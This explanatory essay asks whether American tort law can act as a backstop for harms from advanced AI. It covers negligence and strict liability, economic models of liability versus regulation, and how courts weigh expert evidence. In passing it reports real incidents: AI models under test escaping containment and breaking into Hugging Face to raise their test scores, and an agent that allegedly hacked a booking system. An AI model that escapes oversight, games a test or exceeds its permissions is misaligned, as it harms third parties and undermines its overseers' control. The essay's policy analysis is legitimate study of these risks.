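# Can courts serve as the backstop for harms from advanced AI?

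## What does it mean for courts to be the backstop?

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and claim money for it. A tort is any civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as careless driving or the sale of a defective ladder. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), judges rather than legislatures developed many of its basic principles, case by case. Tort law applies by default, so a person hurt by a new kind of machine can go to court without waiting for a new statute.

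A backstop is the protection that remains when earlier ones fail. With a dangerous technology, the earlier protections are companies' voluntary care and ex ante regulation, meaning rules, tests or permits that apply before any harm happens. If both fail and somebody gets hurt, the remaining protection is ex post liability, a court-enforced duty to pay for harm after it happens. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses the word in this sense when it describes the "ex post backstop provided by the tort system". Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, calls American oversight of AI development "anemic and haphazard" and expects tort law to govern many of its risks until stronger oversight is in place. If that is right, courts are currently one of the main controls on AI rather than a last resort.

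### Advanced AI and its harms

In December 2026, "advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose models and the agents that companies build on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform many kinds of task, from writing text and code to operating a computer, whereas older systems did one job. A handful of developers (the companies that train and release models) lead the field, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Agents are systems that carry out plans with little human oversight, and they now write software, do research and deal with customers. The report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. The harms range from harm to one person, such as the suicide of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged, to catastrophes that kill thousands.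 Such catastrophes are no longer a remote possibility. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) sets out three hypothetical cases that make the legal questions concrete. In the escape case, researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. In the theft case, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the misuse case, a company releases a model without careful safety checks or effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he could not have built alone.

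All three cases now have real counterparts. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the first. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had found an unknown flaw in a software-download service, used it to reach the open internet, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for information that raised their test scores. A smaller version of the theft case comes from Australia, where a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). For the misuse case, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* cites Anthropic's disclosure that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in attempted intrusions.

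### The three jobs

The most familiar job of a backstop is to compensate victims. Damages, the money that a court awards, are meant to put the injured person back where she was, so someone who carelessly destroys $3,000 worth of property owes $3,000. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), two economists who study law, question how much this adds. They point out that insurers already cover some or all of the losses of many accident victims, so a lawsuit can be an expensive way to pay for the same loss twice. This objection has some force in the theft case, where a bank may well reimburse its customer, but much less when someone has lost a child.

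The second function of courts is deterrence. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money preventing it, and courts can add punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, for especially bad conduct. Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical here too. They argue that customers and regulators already push the makers of many widely sold products towards safety, and that the threat of suit may add little. But the argument about customers does not apply to most victims of an escape or of a criminal's worm, because they are strangers to the developer and have no business to take elsewhere.

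Courts also bring facts to light. Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that tort suits are sometimes the only way to make products safer when manufacturers conceal what they know. Center for Progressive Reform's *The Omniscient Agency Myth* gives the example of the Dalkon Shield, a faulty contraceptive device, where lawsuits led Congress to legislate. Bringing facts to light may matter more for AI than the courts' other two jobs, because developers hold most of the information. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Booth explains that the incident-reporting laws of California and New York apply only where an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

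But courts bring facts to light only after somebody sues. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an August 2026 AFP report published by eNCA. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, Axios reports, so the facts may still come out even if Hugging Face doesn't sue.

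### One lawsuit from complaint to appeal

Suppose that in the escape case the worm disables a hospital's infusion pump and injures a patient. The patient (the plaintiff) sues the developer (the defendant) by filing a complaint, which sets out her injury, how the developer caused it and what she wants from the court. Plaintiffs usually want money, but she can also ask for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, which a judge can grant before trial. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, she can bring such a case in federal court if the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Otherwise she files in a state court, which has its own version of the same stages.

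The developer has 21 days to answer, and may well move to dismiss the case first. A judge decides this motion alone, before anyone has produced evidence, by taking the complaint's factual allegations as true and asking whether they amount to a claim that the law recognises. Until 2007, a federal complaint survived unless "no set of facts" could support it. The Supreme Court then began requiring enough facts to make the claim plausible, a change that the *Harvard Law Review* traces in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). A plausible claim need not be probable, as FindLaw's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary* explains, but a bare assertion that the developer was careless is not enough. The patient therefore has to describe what went wrong inside the developer's laboratory before she has seen any of its records.

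If the judge lets the case go on, discovery begins. Each side can compel the other to hand over documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions. The patient could get the developer's test logs, its internal messages about containment, and sworn testimony from the engineer who set up the test environment. The judge resolves disputes over what either side must produce. The public sees little of this, because depositions do not take place in open court and what the parties exchange does not enter the trial record.

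Both sides will then want experts to explain the evidence. In federal court, a judge first decides, under Rule 702 and the *Daubert* case, whether an expert's qualifications and methods are good enough for a jury to hear the testimony. Either party can also ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if no dispute of fact requires a trial and the law clearly favors one side. A plaintiff whose only expert on how the worm escaped has been excluded is in serious danger of losing the case at this point, before it reaches a jury.

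Most suits end before trial, through a ruling of this kind or through a settlement, in which the defendant typically pays and the plaintiff drops the claim. The terms and some of the evidence often stay secret. A settlement can therefore compensate the patient while other hospitals and developers learn nothing from the case.

Civil trials have become very rare in federal courts. In the year to June 1990, 4.3% of the civil cases that federal courts closed had reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In the year to September 2025, the share was 0.4%, or 1,681 of 407,379 cases, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*, and 1,182 of those trials had a jury. The mix of cases affects these figures, which include prisoners' petitions and Social Security disputes. One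 category of personal injury suit accounts for 162,125 of the 2025 cases but only 115 of the trials, probably because courts closed large mass torts (many similar claims against the same defendants) in bulk. Leaving that category out raises the share only to about 0.6%.

If the patient's case is one of the few that reach trial, six to twelve jurors will hear it, unless both sides agree to have a judge decide. The judge rules on what evidence the jurors may hear and explains the law to them. The jurors decide whether the developer is responsible and how much it owes, and in federal court they must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. The standard of proof is "preponderance of the evidence", which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains as more likely than not. That means a probability above 50%, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

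The loser can normally appeal. A panel of judges then checks whether the proceedings were fair and whether the trial court applied the law correctly. U.S. Courts' *Appeals* describes the argument as centered on legal principles. The panel hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence. If the jurors misunderstood how the worm got out, an appeal is poorly suited to correcting their mistake.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

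In Ramakrishnan's reading of American law, negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The plaintiff has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found that every state used this four-element scheme, with perhaps two exceptions.

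Duty is usually easy to establish. Whitfield Law's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. That duty doesn't depend on the patient having dealt with the developer.

Breach means that the developer fell short of that care. To decide whether it did, courts look at expert opinion, earlier cases and industry practice, and they treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. Complying with the statute helps a defendant but does not normally decide the question. In the escape case, the parties would argue over whether a careful laboratory would have given a worm-writing model any access to a network. Answers to questions like that are only now becoming settled.

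To prove causation, the patient must show that she would have escaped injury if the developer had been careful. She must also show that the link between the carelessness and the injury is close enough, which mostly depends on whether the developer could have foreseen this sort of harm. The July incident has helped future plaintiffs show foreseeability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that proving it "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

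Misuse cases are harder because a criminal, rather than the company, directly harms the victim. Courts tend not to hold the company liable if it could not have foreseen the crime. AI companies would find that difficult to claim after years of issuing public warnings. But van der Merwe and colleagues caution that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that some states have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings.

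The theft case is difficult on the element of damage, because negligence law protects bodies and property well but covers purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it plausible in 2024 that the developer would be liable in all three of their cases. Ramakrishnan, a co-author, has since analyzed a similar case, in which a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a consumer, and concludes that no one, including the developer, would be liable under existing negligence doctrine. The later analysis is much more detailed, and money missing from an account looks much like the loss it describes. If an employee had done the hacking on company business, the employer would be liable even if it had not been careless, but American law has no such rule for software.

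Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove breach. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and what good it does. The Tech Policy Press article argues for putting advanced AI in this class. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so if they regard AI as socially useful, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts seldom apply the rule to a dangerous object once it has left its maker's possession. Given that limit, the escape case is the best of the three candidates for strict liability, because the developer never released the system.

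Product liability works almost the other way round. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. The Congressional Research Service presents this as strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues more accurately describe it as a mix of strict and fault-based standards that varies from state to state. Nothing was sold in the escape case, so these rules would not apply. They fit the theft case far better, because most people would consider a money-making assistant that robs bank accounts defective. In the misuse case, the model did what its user wanted, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the missing safeguards were the defect.

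All of this assumes that an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product or a service. The European Union has gone further with a directive that takes effect in December 2026, which Axios reports will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

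## When does theory favour lawsuits over rules made in advance?

A government worried about a dangerous activity can leave injured people to sue, or it can tell companies in advance what precautions to take. Economists compare the two by adding the cost of precautions to the cost of the harm that still happens, and prefer whichever system makes the total smaller. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave this comparison its standard form. He argued that lawsuits look better when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, and that rules look better when companies could do more harm than they can pay for or would probably escape suit. Lawsuits also tend to cost less to run, because a court has no work to do until somebody gets hurt.

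### What a self-interested firm will pay for

Any such comparison needs a measure of how much care is enough. American lawyers usually take theirs from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), he had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving a barge unattended in New York harbor, where it broke loose and sank. Hand weighed the burden of a precaution, B, against the probability of an accident, P, times the loss it would cause, L. Care requires the precaution when

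B < P × L.

If a watchman costs $100 and removes a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, the owner should hire him, because $100 is less than the expected loss of $500. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so P has to mean how much the precaution lowers the probability of the loss.

A firm that cares only about its own money does a different sum. Harm to strangers costs it nothing unless a court makes it pay, and no court can collect more than the firm owns. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works this out with five quantities: spending on care (x), the chance of an accident at that level of care (p(x)), the harm if one happens (h), the chance of being sued for it (q) and the firm's assets (y). Society wants the level of care that minimizes

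x + p(x) × h,

but the firm chooses the level that minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y},

where min{h, y} means whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. In Shavell's model anyone sued for harm he caused has to pay. Real plaintiffs often lose, so it is better to read q as the chance that a court holds the firm liable.

Now take a single precaution that costs B and lowers the chance of an accident from p₀ to p₁. Without it, the firm expects to pay p₀ × q × min{h, y}. With it, the firm expects to pay B + p₁ × q × min{h, y}. Subtracting one from the other, the firm takes the precaution only if

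B < (p₀ − p₁) × q × min{h, y}.

Under the Hand formula, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A firm instead compares the cost with the damages it would expect to avoid paying. The two tests match if the firm is certain to be held liable and can pay in full. Otherwise the expected damages are lower than the expected harm, and the firm will skip some precautions that are worth having. A firm that cannot pay what a court would award is called judgment-proof.

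Suppose a developer could spend $500 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would save society an expected $5 billion, ten times its cost. But if the developer is worth $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected saving is half a percent of $10 billion, or $50 million. That is a tenth of the cost, so the developer would skip the precaution even if it were certain to lose in court. With an even chance of losing, its expected saving falls to $25 million.

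The developer in this example already knows the exact odds and would pay out all its assets, so better information or a harsher judge would not change its decision. It would need at least $100 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself, or $200 billion if it had only an even chance of being held liable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could meet that threshold, but a younger developer might not.

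### What goes wrong with rules

In Shavell's model, a regulator can make every firm take care, however poor it is, but cannot see how much harm each one might do. It therefore sets a single standard, which is right for a firm whose potential harm is average. Safer firms then take too much care and more dangerous firms too little.

His numerical example shows when liability alone works better than a single standard of care. Accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes them, and the best single standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone works better if each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and it still does at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the standard works better.

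Using both is often best. In the first of those cases, the regulator should require only $70 of care, which affects just the few parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. Everyone else already spends more for fear of being sued. In the middle case, the best standard is $76. In the last case, it returns to $86.12, and the threat of suit adds nothing. Lawsuits alone are best in this basic version only if every injurer is certain to be sued and able to pay.

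Shavell thought that American law followed this pattern, but only roughly, because interest groups also shape it. Lawsuits work well when someone cuts down a tree and it lands on the neighbor's garage, since no agency could have known much about that tree, the person who cut it down can afford the damage, and the neighbor knows whom to sue. He thought rules made in advance were better suited to nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects, because the losses can exceed any company's assets and victims often cannot trace an illness to its source.

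The model leaves out a problem that matters a great deal for AI, which is that a firm facing a negligence rule may not know how much care a court will demand. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) studied this problem in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. Uncertainty about the legal standard has two opposing effects. A careless firm might escape liability, which weakens its reason to be careful. But each extra dollar spent on care also improves the firm's odds in court, and that can be worth more to it than the reduction in risk. Firms therefore tend to take too much care when the uncertainty is mild and too little when it is severe.

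Where firms would otherwise take too little care, a regulatory minimum brings them up to a tolerable level, and the threat of lawsuits can push them further. On this view, regulation and lawsuits are complements. As in Shavell's model, the minimum can be lower than it would have to be if no one could sue. AI developers probably face severe uncertainty about their legal duties, since courts have barely begun to decide how much care an AI laboratory must take. That uncertainty is a reason to set some minimum early.

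### Who knows more about AI?

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues gave tort law "an important, albeit subsidiary, role" in governing advanced AI. They wrote that society should probably prefer regulation if forced to choose between the two. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that tort law should have the main role and regulation the subsidiary one.

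AI developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. The textbook remedy is to make them pay, usually through a tax, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that liability is a better fit for AI. A carbon tax works because it is easy to say how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to global warming and very hard to trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, Weil argues, nobody can put a price on the risk of a given training run, but when a model does harm, investigators can often trace the harm to that model and its developer.

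He argues that developers understand their models far better than any agency does, so they should decide which precautions to take. He also argues that a jury decides after a system has failed, when the failure has revealed something about how dangerous the system was, while a regulator has to guess beforehand. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that regulators will know less than the companies and that courts can adapt to new technology case by case. They add that an industry will find it harder to capture many courts in many states than one agency.

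However, firms may know more than the regulator and still not know enough. Weil says that no one knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Under liability, each firm decides how careful to be based on its own estimate of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when those estimates differ, the companies that release most eagerly will be those that think their models safest, whether or not they are right. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. A rule binds firms regardless of how safe they think their models are. In an extension of his model, Shavell similarly finds that regulation does better when the danger is much greater than firms believe and only the regulator knows it.

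Weil would address the winner's curse by requiring developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. An over-optimistic developer would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer before releasing a model. This is a good solution, though Weil admits that it makes his scheme partly a form of regulation as well as liability.

He has a weaker answer to the problem that liability can discourage firms from learning about risks. When a company tests its model for dangerous behavior, it creates documents that can later help a plaintiff prove the company knew of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues mentioned this problem in 2024. Two years later Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, made it central to his case for regulation, because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. He argues that strict liability would not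 remove the problem, since proof that a company knew of a danger could still bring punitive damages. A legal duty to test and report addresses it directly. So even if developers know more than officials, there is a strong case for rules that make developers find out more and share it.

### Could developers pay, and would anyone sue them?

Both sides accept that ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe it could not pay for. Weil would have juries add punitive damages in near-miss cases, where a smaller accident reveals that risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues would turn to regulation instead.

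Ramakrishnan argues that the choice of liability rule also matters, and that negligence works better than strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. If a trillion-dollar disaster would already bankrupt it, it gains nothing by keeping the damage from reaching five trillion. Under negligence, a developer that takes more care might not be held liable. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm and has three safety regimes to choose from. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures, and add the cost of each regime to the losses expected under it.

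| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of disaster | Expected total for society | Expected total for the firm under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

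Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic regime. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If the advanced regime were sure to satisfy a jury, its total cost to the firm would fall to $50 million, below the $60 million for the basic regime, and the firm would switch. The comprehensive regime, which is by far the best for society in this example, would cost the firm $200 million even if it guaranteed victory in court. The firm would therefore not choose it under negligence, but a regulator could require it.

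The chance of a lawsuit depends heavily on the kind of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if an AI system helps a thief steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Weil concedes that damage to elections or public debate does not fit tort law. He also imagines a case in which Meta publishes a powerful model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. No court would hold Meta liable, so q, Shavell's term for the chance of suit, is zero. Weil accepts that openly released models may need some direct regulation.

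Developers can also reduce their own chance of being sued. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of who used it and for what. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, victims of a later attack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan observes that liability can therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. He thinks this effect is worse under strict liability, because under a negligence rule a careless choice of release counts against the developer in court.

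### Running costs

Each lawsuit is expensive. In his survey of accident law, Shavell counts lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the cost of operating the courts. But regulators have to check on careful and careless firms alike, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Shavell returned to this contrast in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). In the extreme case where proper care removes all danger, a liability system that induced such care would cost nothing to run, while a regulator would still have to pay its inspectors.

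This advantage is large when millions of people could cause the harm, as with drivers or tree owners. It is probably small for the most advanced AI, because only a handful of companies build it. Inspectors' salaries would be trivial compared with what those companies spend on training, though delays to useful products could cost much more.

### Calibration and innovation

In Shavell's model, regulation errs because the regulator applies one standard to firms that differ, and Weil raises the same objection to AI rules. Under liability, a developer that creates twice the expected harm faces twice the expected damages, and it can look for the cheapest way to reduce them. An agency has to write rules and keep updating them, and even a capable one will make some too strict and others too lax. This is Weil's best argument where developers can pay for the harm and victims can trace it. Where they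 can't, damages stop growing with the harm, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues say that even perfectly calibrated tort rules would deter too little. The argument is also weaker where there are only a few developers, because a regulator need not apply one standard to all of them.

Weil prefers strict liability, which he considers easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. By Ramakrishnan's account, Weil has since added that negligence covers only the precautions a developer takes, not its decision to build or release a model whose dangers no precaution could remove. Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. Courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason why they could not apply the same reasoning to an AI developer.

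The two camps disagree most about innovation. Weil argues that regulation is good at enforcing existing safety practices, but that these are not good enough for advanced AI. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to invent better ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives developers a clear incentive to go beyond what regulation requires, but they worry that it would also suppress useful models. Many benefits of AI go to people who pay the developer little or nothing, so a developer that bears all the costs of a model and collects only some of the benefits may hold back a model that is good for society overall.

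Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replied in 2026 that a general subsidy wouldn't affect the decisions that matter. For example, a developer must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever a user relies on the answer to self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often, even if the government subsidizes its research generously. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of question would help, and running one would require expertise that Weil doubts regulators have. The reply is convincing for such everyday uses. It is weaker against strict liability for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because society may want the developer to err on the side of refusing. But Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could find a workable way to separate such capabilities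 from others.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that even when the liability rule is right, courts' mistakes make litigation unpredictable, which can keep firms out of activities that would benefit society. If officials examine the risks beforehand and set a standard, firms that meet it can face smaller penalties or, in some situations, no liability. Regulation then increases activity. How much this matters for AI depends on how often courts get technical questions wrong.

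Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about when to regulate. In September 2024, a few months after the article that gave tort law a subsidiary role, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, because the understanding of AI safety was young and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought that the understanding was still young but the capabilities were arriving, and he now considers regulation urgent. Shavell's model partly supports this change. Officials may be no better informed than in 2024, but if the harm a developer could do now exceeds what it could pay, an imperfect rule can still be better than relying on lawsuits alone.

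## How well do judges and juries handle expert evidence?

The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only if courts can tell a careful company from a careless one. In a dispute about AI, that will depend largely on experts. In American courts, the trial judge decides which experts the jury may hear. Excluding a sound expert may let a careless developer pay nothing, while admitting an unsound one may make a developer pay for harm it did not cause. Trial judges usually have no scientific training, and the test for admitting experts has changed several times over the past century.

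### What the judge has to decide

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Other state and federal courts adopted the test. It required little scientific knowledge. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a judge could essentially count how many experts in the field accepted a method. But a sound new method fails the test until the field accepts it, which would be a serious problem in a subject as young as AI safety.

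In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects that the plaintiffs blamed on the drug Bendectin, the Supreme Court held that federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable, rather than rely on general acceptance alone. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, did not include a general acceptance test. The Court suggested five factors, none of them decisive on its own: whether the method can be tested or has been tested, whether it has gone through peer review and publication, how often it gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for using it, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

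Suppose the patient with the disabled infusion pump has an expert who uses server logs to reconstruct how the worm got out of the laboratory. Under *Frye*, the judge would ask whether security researchers generally accept this method. Under *Daubert*, the judge would also ask whether anyone has tested it on break-ins whose route was already known, and how often it got the route wrong. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the *Daubert* approach would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

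The plaintiffs in *Daubert* still lost, even though the decision appeared to relax the old rule. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges gave weight to whether the experts had done their research independently or only for the lawsuit. The Bendectin experts had done theirs for the lawsuit, nobody had peer-reviewed it, and they had not explained their methods, so the court excluded their testimony. Few people outside the developers have studied how an AI model escapes from a laboratory, so the patient's expert could face the same objection. An expert without independent research can still testify by pointing to other objective support, such as an article published by someone else.

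In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a man with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer from his, and on four studies of people. Two of the four showed no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and the subjects of the last had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts because there was an "analytical gap" between these studies and their conclusion. Justice Stevens thought it wrong to reject the studies one by one, since an expert can reasonably draw a conclusion from all the evidence together.

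The Court also held in *Joiner* that appeals courts may overturn such a ruling only if the trial judge abused their discretion. Two judges can therefore rule in opposite ways on the same expert, and both rulings can survive appeal. This adds to developers' uncertainty about how much care the law demands.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must also screen testimony from engineers and other experts who do not claim to be scientists. A tire expert had devised his own four-factor test for deciding whether a defect had caused a blowout, then discounted evidence that pointed to poor inflation under that test. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony, saying that experts must use "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work. This may be the most useful test for AI cases, because much of what engineers know about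 AI models comes from practice rather than peer-reviewed research.

Even so, many judges kept leaving doubts about an expert's data or reasoning to the jury, encouraged by a remark in *Daubert* about "shaky but admissible evidence." In 2023 the federal judiciary amended Rule 702 to correct this. The side offering an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement of the rule, and the expert must not claim more than the method supports. State courts can set their own standards. Many have adopted something like *Daubert* and others have kept *Frye*, so the patient's choice of court could determine whether her expert can testify.

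### Do judges understand the science?

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that some possible observation could prove a scientific claim wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. Far more understood peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can check without knowing much science.

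A mistake about error rates can decide a case. Suppose an expert has a test for tracing malicious code to the AI model that wrote it. The test matches the right model 95% of the time and any given wrong model 5% of the time. If 20 models could equally well have written the code, a match with the defendant's model means only a 50% chance that it wrote the code, because the test will match an average of 0.95 wrong models out of 19, as well as 0.95 right ones. That falls just short of the civil standard of more likely than not, even though the test sounds like strong proof.

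Some experts do not understand error rates either. Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, quotes a judge who knew enough to press a forensic expert on the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted."

The Gatowski survey is now a quarter of a century old, and a large minority of its judges came from states that did not follow *Daubert*, so they had less reason to know the terms. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* (Jurs, 2015) is the closest thing to an update. Jurs asked 996 state judges in six states which factors they found helpful, and received 158 complete replies (16%). General acceptance came first, at 96%, and error rate came last, at 70%, perhaps partly because three of the six states still used *Frye*, under which general acceptance is the legal test. The judges who answered may also have been unusually interested in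 the subject, and finding a factor helpful does not show that they understood it.

In a 2000 experiment that tested this more directly, the psychologists Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not affect whether the judges would admit the study.

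Meixner and Seidman Diamond (2014), in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, reached a much more favorable view of judges. They examined 208 federal district court cases and counted how many words the judges wrote about each factor. Earlier researchers had found that judges seldom discussed error rates. Meixner and Seidman Diamond counted any direct assessment of a method's validity as a discussion of its potential for error, even if the judge gave no number. By that definition, judges discussed error more often and at greater length than any other factor, and what they wrote about it predicted whether they admitted the evidence.

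A long analysis can still be wrong, and federal judges have law clerks and extensive briefs to help them. The briefs may also explain why the two findings differ. The Florida judges had to notice the flaw themselves, whereas in a real dispute the other side's lawyers have a strong incentive to point it out. If this explanation is right, judges do best when both sides can afford good experts. A large AI developer will surely expose the weaknesses in an injured person's expert evidence, but the injured person may not be able to afford to do the same to the developer's.

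Judges became stricter after *Daubert*. Jurs summarizes a 2001 study of published opinions in federal civil cases by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the research organization RAND. In the four years before the decision, an expert's reliability was at issue in 68% to 71% of the cases they examined, compared with 76% to 89% in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find the expert unreliable.

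Published opinions are a poor guide to ordinary practice, because judges tend to write them when something is in dispute. Two-thirds of the judges in Jurs's survey said they saw challenges to expert evidence in 5% or fewer of their cases with experts. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, avoided this problem by surveying federal judges directly in 1991 and 1998. They found that judges had become more likely to examine expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it. However, none of these researchers checked whether the rulings were correct, so a rise in exclusions could mean that judges were stopping more bad science or more good science.

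### How juries compare with judges

Once the judge has admitted an expert, the jury decides whether to believe the testimony. Juries usually reach the verdict the judge would have reached, despite the common complaint that untrained jurors are bound to assess experts worse than a judge. For their 1966 book *The American Jury*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided the cases their juries heard. In about 4,000 civil trials, judge and jury agreed 78% of the time on who should win. When they disagreed, the jury favored the plaintiff only slightly more often than the judge did. In criminal trials, disagreement was no more common when the judge thought the evidence hard to follow. In 2005 Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found essentially the same rate of agreement in a newer set of criminal trials.

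The agreement between judges and juries is good evidence that replacing juries with judges would change fairly few results, but much weaker evidence that juries are right. If most judges misunderstand error rates, a jury that agrees with the judge may have made the same mistake.

McAuliff, Kovera and the psychologist Gabriel Nuñez tested that possibility in 2009. They gave about 250 people eligible for jury service a summary of a fictional child sexual abuse case, in which a defense expert described a study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility. The quality of the study varied between participants. They thought less of the study when it had no control group, but they did not notice when something other than the supposed cause could explain the result, or when the researcher's expectations could have influenced it. None of the flaws affected their verdicts.

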